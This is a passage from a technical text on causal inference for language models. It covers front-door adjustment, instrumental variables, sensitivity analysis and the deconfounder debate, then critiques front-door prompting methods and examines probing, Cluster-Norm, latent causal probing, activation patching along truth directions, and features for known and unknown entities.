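We first find the effect of X on M. The only backdoor path between them is X ← U → Y ← M, and it is closed because Y is a collider. M therefore has the same distribution whether we observe X = x or set X to x, that is, P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). Storage raises the chance of a mention by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

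The second step is to find the effect of M on Y. Here the backdoor path M ← X ← U → Y is open, but conditioning on X blocks it, so X can serve as the control variable in the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

with a mention: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70
without a mention: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40

Because storage works only through the mention, we can chain the two steps together:

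P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

stored: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64
not stored: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46

The effect of storage is 0.18. The naive comparison gives 0.74 − 0.36 = 0.38, more than twice as much.

We can check this by constructing an example that would produce the table. Half of the subjects are popular, and the model has stored 75% of the facts about them but only 25% of the facts about obscure subjects. When its reasoning mentions the relevant fact, the model correctly answers 90% of questions about popular subjects and 50% of questions about obscure ones. When it doesn't, those rates fall to 60% and 20%. For both kinds of subject, storing a fact raises the chance of a mention by 0.6, and a mention raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.3, so the true effect of storage on accuracy is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Front-door adjustment recovers this effect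 without data on which subjects are popular.

But a different world would produce the same table. Suppose nothing confounds storage and correctness, and the model can also use a stored fact without writing it down. The graph then has a direct arrow from X to Y and no U, and the total effect of storage is the naive difference, 0.38. In both worlds, accuracy is 0.20 higher for stored facts than for other facts with the same M. This 0.20 is confounding in the first world and the direct effect in the second. More data on X, M and Y would not help us choose between them. If the graph has both a hidden confounder and a direct arrow, we cannot tell from the data how much of the 0.20 comes from each.

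The formula also fails if the hidden confounder affects the mediator. Suppose the chances of storage, a mention and a correct answer depend only on popularity, so storage affects neither the reasoning nor the answer. These chances are 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9 for popular subjects, and 0.25, 0.2 and 0.3 for obscure ones. The naive difference is 0.30 and front-door adjustment gives about 0.09, which is closer to the true effect of zero but still wrong.

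### Instrumental variables

An instrument is a variable that affects the input and has no other connection with the output. In the teaching experiment from the previous section, the random choice of which facts to teach can serve as an instrument for storage. Comparing taught facts with untaught ones gave only the effect of teaching, and the instrumental-variable method converts it into the effect of storage. With T for teaching, the graph is

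T → X → Y
X ← U → Y

Teaching raises the share of stored facts by 0.70 and accuracy by 0.28. If all of its influence on accuracy passes through storage, the effect of storage is

(E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0]) / (E[X | T = 1] − E[X | T = 0]) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40

If storage matters more for some facts than for others, this ratio is the average effect for facts that the model stores when taught. It doesn't measure the effect for facts that the model failed to learn.

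The exclusion condition is the assumption that T affects Y only through X. Randomising T does not guarantee it. The training documents might make the model more familiar with a subject, and so better at guessing, even when it does not store the fact. If this added 0.05 to accuracy on every taught fact, the estimate would be (0.28 + 0.05) / 0.70 = 0.47. The error grows when the instrument is weak. If the model stored only 10% of what it was taught, the same 0.05 would make the estimate (0.04 + 0.05) / 0.10 = 0.90.

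### Sensitivity analysis

A researcher with neither a suitable mediator nor an instrument can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. VanderWeele and Ding proposed the E-value for this purpose in 2017. It uses the risk ratio, RR, which is the chance of the outcome with the input divided by the chance without it. For a ratio above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

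In the front-door example, RR = 0.74 / 0.36 = 2.06, so E is about 3.5. A confounder cannot explain the whole association if the ratios measuring its associations with storage and with correctness are both below 3.5. In the invented world with popular and obscure subjects, popular ones are three times as common among stored facts as among the others, and popularity multiplies accuracy by at most 2.5. Both ratios are below 3.5, so popularity cannot explain the whole association, which agrees with the true effect being above zero.

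Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, do the same for linear regression and measure a confounder's strength by the variance it explains. Let R²_X be the share of the variance in the input that it explains, and R²_Y the share it explains of the variance in the output that the input leaves over. The size of the bias is

√(R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X)) × SD(Y after removing X) / SD(X)

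where SD is the standard deviation. Popularity explains 25% of the variance in storage and 14.2% of the remaining variance in correctness, so the bias is √(0.142 × 0.25 / 0.75) × 0.46 / 0.50 = 0.20. This is exactly the gap between the naive 0.38 and the true 0.18. To bring the estimate down to zero, a confounder would have to explain about 34% of both.

In practice, nobody knows these shares for an unmeasured variable. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing it with a measured one, for example by asking how the estimate would change if the hidden confounder were twice as strong as the participant's profession. Judging whether that is a reasonable upper limit requires knowledge of the subject matter.

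### Inferring the confounder from many causes

In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2018) proposed recovering the hidden confounder from the data. Their example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because action films employ certain actors and tend to earn more than comedies. Even if nobody recorded the genres, the casts contain some information about them, because actors who work in the same genre keep appearing together.

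Their method, the deconfounder, has three steps. The analyst first fits a factor model to the casts, which gives each film a few hidden numbers such that, among films with the same numbers, one actor's presence doesn't help predict another's. The analyst then calculates each film's numbers from its cast, and finally controls for them as if they were the confounder. The analyst can test the factor model by using it to predict held-out parts of the casts. Wang and Blei also have to assume that no hidden variable affects both revenue and the presence of just one actor, since the factor model can only detect variables that create correlations between actors.

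The proposal led to a long dispute. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, objected that an analyst can learn from the casts how a hidden variable affects the actors but not how strongly it affects revenue. In his linear example, the same data fit effects ranging from the opposite sign to nearly twice the true size. He also proved that learning from the data exactly how the hidden variable and the causes vary together is not enough to determine the causal effects, unless there is no confounding or the analyst restricts the form of the relationship with the outcome.

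Imai and Jiang (2019) stressed in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* that overlap fails. The substitute confounder is calculated from the cast, so each cast has only one value of it, but adjusting for genre requires the revenue of the same cast in different genres.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, attacked the central inference. Suppose two fair coin tosses represent two causes, and W represents a potential outcome, the result that some fixed setting of the causes would produce. W is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Each coin alone is independent of W, and the coins are independent of each other, but together they determine W. A third, unrelated coin meets the requirement for a substitute confounder, because the two causes are independent given its value,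 but controlling for it removes no confounding.

Wang and Blei (2020) replied in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* that this example breaks their assumptions, which they now stated more precisely. The causes must determine the substitute exactly, and two coins give no information about an unrelated third. Ogburn and colleagues then agreed that the new assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but argued that they make the original theorems about effects fail. Those theorems use the expected outcome for causes and substitute values that cannot occur together, which is like asking for the average of Y when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei acknowledge the lack of overlap and rely on further technical assumptions to handle it.

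The most damaging criticism for anyone who wants to use the method came from Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*. A substitute calculated from the causes adds no information to them, so a sufficiently flexible regression on all the causes already contains whatever the deconfounder could contribute. They proved that such a regression also becomes unbiased as the number of causes grows, under the deconfounder's own assumptions. Take one confounder that affects each of m causes with coefficient θ and the outcome with coefficient γ, and let each cause have independent noise with variance σ². Their formula then gives every estimated effect a bias of

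θγ / (mθ² + σ²)

If θ, γ and σ² are all 1, the bias is 0.25 with three causes and 0.01 with 99. This improvement comes from having many causes that the confounder strongly affects, and doesn't require the factor model. The improvement disappears if the confounder's influence on each cause shrinks fast enough as causes are added. D'Amour's example includes such a case, where the error stays the same fraction of the effect regardless of the number of causes.

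Grimmer and colleagues repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither method reliably beat the other. On the film data, both methods estimated that the comics writer Stan Lee, who appears in Marvel's superhero films for a total of 200 seconds, multiplied revenue more than eightfold. This effect was larger than that of any of the 900 other actors, and it implied that his cameos were worth $15.5 billion. Adjusting for the film's budget gave much more reasonable results. Budget is the kind of confounder the deconfounder should have recovered, because it affects many casting decisions at once.

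Later theory is more favourable, within limits. Adams (2024), in *Causal Inference and Causal Discovery with Latent Variables*, justifies substitute adjustment when the causes are independent given the confounder, and relates the error in the effects to the error in recovering the confounder. In an earlier reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) themselves advised against using the method when the causes affect one another, and warned that it reduces bias but increases variance. In their 2020 paper, they add that researchers still have to try to measure confounders, which is sound advice given the film results.

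Models that learn from captioned images can pick up accidental associations between objects. Some developers tried to remove these with a related technique, in which the model finds and adjusts for confounding objects during training. In *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models*, Cornille, Laenen and Moens (2022) call this AutoDeconfounding. They retrained one such model, DeVLBERT, and the ordinary model it was based on, ViLBERT, so that the two differed only in the technique. DeVLBERT's reported improvement on later tasks disappeared. Two altered versions of DeVLBERT, designed to isolate the supposedly useful component, did as well as the retrained original.

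Cornille and colleagues also had people label which objects cause others to be present, and checked whether the models had found real confounders. The retrained DeVLBERT and one altered version did better than chance. The other altered version and the developers' own released model did no better than chance, but scored higher on the later tasks. This undermines the developers' explanation that their gains came from finding confounders.

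### Front-door prompting

Several groups have used the front-door formula to correct biased answers from language models. They take the prompt as X, the model's written reasoning as M and its answer as Y. U is the bias the model learned in pretraining, which they assume affects both the prompt and the answer.

*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) samples many lines of reasoning for a question and groups similar ones, using a small network that turns text into vectors. The size of each group estimates P(m | x). For a typical member of each group, the method searches a training set for worked examples with similar mistakes, each shown with wrong and corrected reasoning. It adds these examples to the prompt and asks the model several times to improve the reasoning and answer, which stands in for averaging over prompts, the second half of the formula.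 The final answer is the one with the most votes, weighted by group size.

The main baseline was self-consistency, which samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common answer. With LLaMA3, Causal Prompting scored higher than this baseline on all seven datasets, by 2.8 to 6.7 percentage points. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the score rose from 82.4% to 88.0%. Zhang and colleagues also tested examples altered to mislead a model that relies on superficial patterns. In sentiment analysis, accuracy on these rose from 73.5% to 78.7%, while accuracy on the originals fell slightly, as expected if the method removes a shortcut. The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker, because accuracy rose on both kinds of example and the gap between them shrank by only about one point.

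*DeCoT*, by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), addresses questions that require outside knowledge. It uses passages supplied in the prompt as an instrument for the written reasoning, and keeps lines of reasoning that have a positive estimated effect on the answer. The exclusion condition requires that a passage affect the answer only through the reasoning. It is doubtful that this holds, since the passage often contains the answer and the model can still read the passage when it writes its final line.

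Zhao and colleagues treat the passage as a confounder to condition on instead. They call the result conditional front-door adjustment. With W for the passage, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_m P(m | x, w) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′, w) P(x′ | w)

Zhao and colleagues sample 30 lines of reasoning and pick five representatives. The model lists the five entities in the passage that matter most to the question and generates a replacement for each. They then make five altered passages, each with a different four of the entities replaced. They score each representative by how often the model still reasons in a similar way when given an altered passage, and how often its answer changes in those cases.

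They compared the methods on four sets of questions, one about science and three that require combining several facts. These are the average percentages of answers that matched the reference exactly:

| Method | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 20.6 | 36.3 | 45.3 |
| DeCoT | 21.4 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| Causal Prompting | 21.3 | 37.9 | 46.3 |
| Conditional front-door | 23.3 | 40.6 | 48.4 |

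The new method was best on every dataset with every model, though all three models are now old and the comparison has no error bars. On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues had reported that Causal Prompting raised GPT-3.5's exact matches from 41.6% to 58.2%, but in Zhao and colleagues' comparison it raised them only from 51.0% to 51.1%. The two groups may have used different questions and prompts, but a gain that depends this much on the set-up is poor evidence for a general correction. A follow-up to the conditional method, *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026), keeps the same premise and uses a sketch of the reasoning as the mediator.

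### Does pretraining bias confound the prompt?

The approach depends on the arrow from U to X, but there is little reason to think this arrow exists. A model's weights don't influence a prompt that somebody else writes, and these benchmark questions existed before the models did. If anything, the arrow could run from X to U, because published questions can end up in training data. A given model's weights are also the same for every question, so its bias cannot vary with the prompt, even if the same culture produced both the questions and the training text.

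An irrelevant name in a question may bias a model's answer because of associations the model learned in training, and this can make the answer wrong. Because the name is part of the prompt, this bias is part of the prompt's causal effect, and removing confounding would not remove it. To remove the bias, a researcher would have to block the path from the name to the answer, for instance by changing the name.

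Since the researcher sets the prompt, they can also measure P(y | do(x)) directly by sending the prompt many times and counting the answers. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the middle name of an actress in the musical *Hairspray*. Out of five samples, GPT-3.5 answered "Jaret" three times and "Marie", the correct answer, twice. They report that "Marie" has the higher probability under do(x). But the five samples already came from an intervention on the prompt, and "Jaret" was the more frequent answer. Five samples are too few to be sure, but the method is evidently estimating something other than P(y | do(x)).

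The algebra points the same way. Zhao and colleagues argue that the question is fixed and drop the sum over x′ from their formula. What remains is

Σ_w P(w) Σ_m P(m | x, w) P(y | m, x, w) = Σ_w P(w) P(y | x, w)

which adjusts for the passage and does nothing about U. In the stored-fact example, the same shortcut gives 0.74 and 0.36, the naive figures. Their estimate of the last factor also counts how often the answer changes when the passage changes, which is not the probability of any particular answer. As a rule of thumb it makes sense, because it favours answers that depend on the supplied passage over answers from memory. It doesn't need the front-door formula to justify it.

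### Does the written reasoning carry the whole effect?

Front-door adjustment also requires that the prompt affect the answer only through the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which the answer did not follow from the written reasoning, and Somov and colleagues often found the same in the editing experiments described earlier. A model still has access to the prompt when it writes the answer, so a direct arrow from X to Y is hard to rule out.

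Zhang and colleagues describe U in one place as bias from pretraining and in another as implicit reasoning that the model follows instead of its written reasoning. The question causes the implicit reasoning, so under the second description U would be a second mediator, on a path that bypasses the written reasoning and violates the first front-door condition.

They also say that they ignore any arrow between U and the reasoning to simplify the graph. But the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a bias that affects one will often affect the other. In the *Hairspray* example, the mistake occurs in the reasoning, where the model picks the wrong actress before it reaches a name. This is the situation in which front-door adjustment gave 0.09 for an effect of zero.

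### Does higher accuracy support the causal account?

Even a perfect estimate of P(y | do(x)) would describe how the model responds to a question, and a biased model's most likely response may be wrong. Accuracy can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to estimating a causal effect. Causal Prompting, for example, gives the model worked examples of mistakes with their corrections, which would probably help whatever the causal graph looked like. It also gives the model several more attempts at each question.

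Zhao and colleagues' tests allow a rough check on the conditional method. They varied the number of representative lines of reasoning. With only one, there is a single candidate answer, so the method cannot use estimated causal effects to rank answers. LLaMA-3 still averaged 39.0% exact matches, compared with 36.3% for self-consistency and 40.6% for the full method. About three fifths of the gain seems to come from choosing a typical line of reasoning. Altering the least relevant entities instead of the most relevant also lowered the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 53.4 to 49.8, slightly below the 50.2 of self-consistency.

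A better test would keep every component except the causal one, as Cornille and colleagues did. Researchers could run self-consistency with the same worked examples and number of attempts, or replace the estimated effects with random scores. They could also fine-tune a model to have a known bias, then check whether the method removes that bias from answers where it causes errors.

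## Following stored knowledge through the model's activations

Front-door prompting treats the written reasoning as the only route from question to answer, but a model can also reach an answer through computations in its activations that it never writes down. A researcher with access to the weights can record the activations to check whether a stored fact appears in them, then overwrite them to check whether the answer depends on its presence there.

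For each token of a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. We can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which a property such as truth may correspond to a direction.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off the activations. The usual kind computes

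p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

where x is the list of activations, θ is a direction, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe can tell new true statements from new false ones, the activations contain information that separates them. But the probe would be just as accurate if the model ignored this information when it answered.

The probe may also have learned a feature that correlates with truth, such as how probable the text is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that for statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement. When the statements were negated, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked probability would therefore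 do well on the plain statements and worse than chance on the negated ones, and a researcher who tested it only on plain statements would not notice the problem.

### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe usually requires labels, and people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a direction in the model's activations without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

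The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always answered 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term rewards confidence by being small only when one of the probabilities is near zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which of the two resulting groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used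 whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also started the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that the activations still contained the right answers when the outputs were wrong.

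Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, in any pattern, and take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such pattern or that training would find it, so the researchers tested this with experiments.

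In one experiment, the language model Chinchilla-70B read film reviews, and the CCS probes had to detect whether each review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated the two words perfectly, though this varied with the random initialization. Two simpler methods that don't use labels, principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation) and k-means clustering, also separated the words. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was still present. The methods without labels had found the most prominent feature, which was now the added word rather than the review's sentiment.

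The second experiment used the kind of cue that users supply. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect was this clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might be detecting whether two words in the prompt match rather than what Alice believes, since both would give the same result. They still expect later methods to have trouble separating a model's knowledge from the beliefs it attributes to other people, because those beliefs can be just as consistent.

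### Removing a prominent feature with Cluster-Norm

It is not obvious how a random word can mislead CCS, since the same word appears in both texts of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by combinations of features, which a model may represent in addition to the features themselves. We can see how this works with three variables that take the values +1 and −1:

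- s is +1 if the text ends in "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative";
- r is +1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative;
- w is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed".

A text is true when its ending s matches the review r, so its truth is the product sr. The word w is the same in both texts of a pair, but the product sw changes sign between them, just as sr does. CCS can therefore use sw to separate "Banana" from "Shed". Subtracting the average over all texts with the same ending doesn't prevent this, because each word appears in half of those texts, so sw averages to zero.

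Cluster-Norm removes sw in four steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token of both texts in every pair.
2. Average the two activations of each pair. This cancels sr and sw, which have opposite signs in the two texts, but keeps w.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages. If the added word is prominent, the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs form separate clusters.
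4. Within each cluster, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, separately for each ending. Then train the probe.

In the "Banana" cluster, every text that ends in "positive" has sw = 1, so subtracting the average leaves zero. The truth feature sr remains if the cluster contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The method resembles adjusting for a confounder, except that the researcher doesn't need to know what the confounder is.

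Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues with Mistral-7B. These are the accuracies at judging the reviews:

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Top principal component with Cluster-Norm | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe trained with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

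Cluster-Norm also helped with random words in five other models. But Alice's explicit opinion misled ordinary CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the CCS probes tracked her answers. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the three models they tried.

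The words and opinions in these tests were random, so unlike a real confounder, they had no correlation with the truth. Suppose "Banana" appeared on 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. The average of r in the "Banana" cluster would be 0.8, and subtracting it would leave the truth feature with 36% of its original variance. If "Banana" appeared on every positive review and no negative ones, the subtraction would remove all of the feature's variance. Ordinary adjustment has the same overlap problem.

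The method could also erase truth if it clustered the reviews by sentiment. The sentiment, r, is the same in both texts of a pair, so it survives the averaging in step 2. If the algorithm put positive and negative reviews in separate clusters, sr would be constant for each ending within a cluster, and step 4 would remove it. Laurito and colleagues assume that the averages contain no information about the answer, which they say seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation.

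Cluster-Norm does not make a probe robust to how a question is worded. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. Adding Cluster-Norm barely changed the scores, which were 0.65 and 0.76. A probe trained with labels scored 0.81 with both prompts, which suggests that the professor prompt made the truth more prominent in the activations without adding much information. Laurito and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

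### The probe's own contribution

Labels let a researcher choose which property the probe looks for, but a flexible probe may learn to compute that property instead of reading it from the model's activations. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, treat this as a problem of mediation. They trained a small language model (350 million parameters) on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text showed each program with its starting and final grids, but never the grids in between. They then trained probes to predict, after each step, the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock.

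The rules of the programming language can affect a probe's accuracy through three paths. They shape the text the language model trains on, the labels the probe trains on, and the labels used to measure the probe's accuracy. Only the effect through the language model's training is evidence about the language model.

Jin and Rinard isolate that effect by keeping the language model and changing the probe's labels. Retraining the model on programs that follow different rules, with the labels kept the same, would also work but would take a lot of compute for a large model. In their method, a second probe has to predict where the robot would have gone if "turn right" meant "turn left", "turn left" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn right". A probe that worked out the robot's path from the list of actions should do equally well under either set of rules. If the first probe does better, some of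 its accuracy must come from the language model.

Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when the language model trained under rules A and the probe's labels follow rules B. With M for the real rules and M′ for the altered ones, the effect we want is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

while the experiment measures

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

If acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), the measured difference can't exceed the effect we want to measure, so a positive difference implies a positive effect. Jin and Rinard also require acc(M′, M′) to be at least as large as acc(M, M), which gives the same guarantee with the two sets of rules swapped. Both conditions hold here by symmetry, because the altered rules only swap the meanings of the actions.

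The correction changed which result looked stronger. With their largest probe, the approximate accuracies were:

| Steps the probe had to predict | Real rules | Altered rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at which some training programs ended | 51% | 36% | 15 points |
| Earlier and later steps | 58% | 51% | 7 points |

The probe has higher raw accuracy on the earlier and later steps, but it could predict most of them almost as well under rules the model had never seen. The higher accuracy therefore may not mean that the model represents those steps better.

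The result depends on which rules are altered. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only left and right turns, the difference was close to zero, which they attribute to the two sets of labels being too similar. The method also needs a plausible alternative to the real rules. One is easy to find for invented facts, since a researcher can assign each invented person a different birthplace, but it is hard to say what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. A positive difference shows only that training put the information into the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations.

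### Activation patching as a mediation experiment

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark used it on prompts that ask whether a statement is true. One prompt ends with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and the other has Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. The experiment has three runs:

1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save its activations.
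2. Run it on the Chicago prompt and record how much more probable "TRUE" is than "FALSE".
3. Run the Chicago prompt again, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. Let the later layers respond, and record the probabilities again.

The change between the second and third runs is the effect of that activation. Repeating the experiment for every token and layer maps where the information that distinguishes the two prompts travels.

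In mediation notation, X is the city (0 for Chicago and 1 for Toronto), M is the activation and Y is the output. The second run gives Y(0, M(0)) and the third gives Y(0, M(1)), so their difference is Pearl's natural indirect effect for this pair of prompts. As with inserted reasoning, the researcher can observe Y(0, M(1)) directly and doesn't need a cross-world assumption.

Marks and Tegmark found three groups of activations with large effects in LLaMA-2-13B: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model had already determined its output. A large effect doesn't show that an activation represents truth. Replacing the activation at a city's name, such as "Chicago", changes which city the rest of the model processes, so the answer would change even if that activation contained only the name. Marks and Tegmark suspected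 that truth was represented at the end of the statement, and tested this separately.

### Does a truth direction change the answer?

The first test was whether probes transfer to new kinds of statement. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two kinds of statement share almost no vocabulary or structure, so a superficial feature of the text is unlikely to explain the transfer. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text with no factual content did worse than chance on some sets where true statements are improbable.

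Next they moved activations along the direction that a probe had found. They added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, by the amount that would turn an average false statement into an average true one as measured by the probe. They subtracted it for true statements. With D for the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the size of the effect on false statements is

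(D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the change raises D for false statements to 0.42, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. A value of 1 means the model treats the false statements exactly like true ones.

All of the tests used statements about Spanish words, while the directions came from other data. Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression, CCS and a simpler method that takes the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

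| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
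| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model their effects on the output differed severalfold. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe found. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features. The tilted direction can separate true from false statements well without being the one the model uses.

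The difference in means between probable and improbable text moved false statements 70% of the way to true, even though that text contained no facts to judge. This makes the other results harder to interpret. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements used in the test, so the test can't separate them well. Repeating it on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would be more informative. Marks and Tegmark also note that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed. The experiment changed how the model labels a statement when asked, but this doesn't show that the same direction matters when the model answers an ordinary question.

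*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason for a model to represent truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in training text, a model can better predict what comes next by tracking whether the text so far is true. A one-layer model trained on data of this kind memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later began to separate true from false along a direction in its activations. In this small model, the truth direction builds on stored facts. It also helps predict whether the surrounding text is reliable, so a prompt full of errors might change how the model uses it.

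### Features for known and unknown names

A model may also represent whether it can recall facts about a subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, as Song and colleagues did with reward models, to find features that were active mostly on known subjects or mostly on unknown ones, whatever the type of subject. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

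To test whether these features affect the model's answers, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown subjects of each type. When they added the "unknown" feature to the activations, the model refused nearly every question. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in the "unknown" feature's direction, it refused far less often than usual. Adding the "known" feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent basketball player.

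Part of the mechanism is in the attention heads, which move information between tokens and normally collect a subject's attributes from its name. Adding the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had stored knowledge of the subject.

Recognition is therefore a second way stored knowledge can affect the output. It influences whether the model answers, but the invented basketball answer shows that it doesn't supply the fact. A model can recognise a name without having stored the relevant fact, so recognition is a poor substitute for knowledge in a test of what produced an answer.

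Known subjects are also more popular than unknown ones, so the features might respond to how familiar a name is, regardless of whether the model has stored facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training, and the "unknown" features were more active, as expected. But new songs have both unfamiliar titles and no stored facts, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

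An experiment with invented people could separate the effect of stored knowledge from the effect of a name's familiarity. The researcher would train a model on documents about all of these people, which would make their names equally familiar, but only a random half of the documents would give the person's birthplace. The researcher would then copy the activation at one person's name into a question about somebody else. Suppose the answer changes to the first person's birthplace 70% of the time if the model learned that birthplace, and 5% of the time, by lucky guesses, if it did not. The difference of 65 percentage points is the effect of the stored birthplace that passes through that activation, excluding any effect of familiarity.

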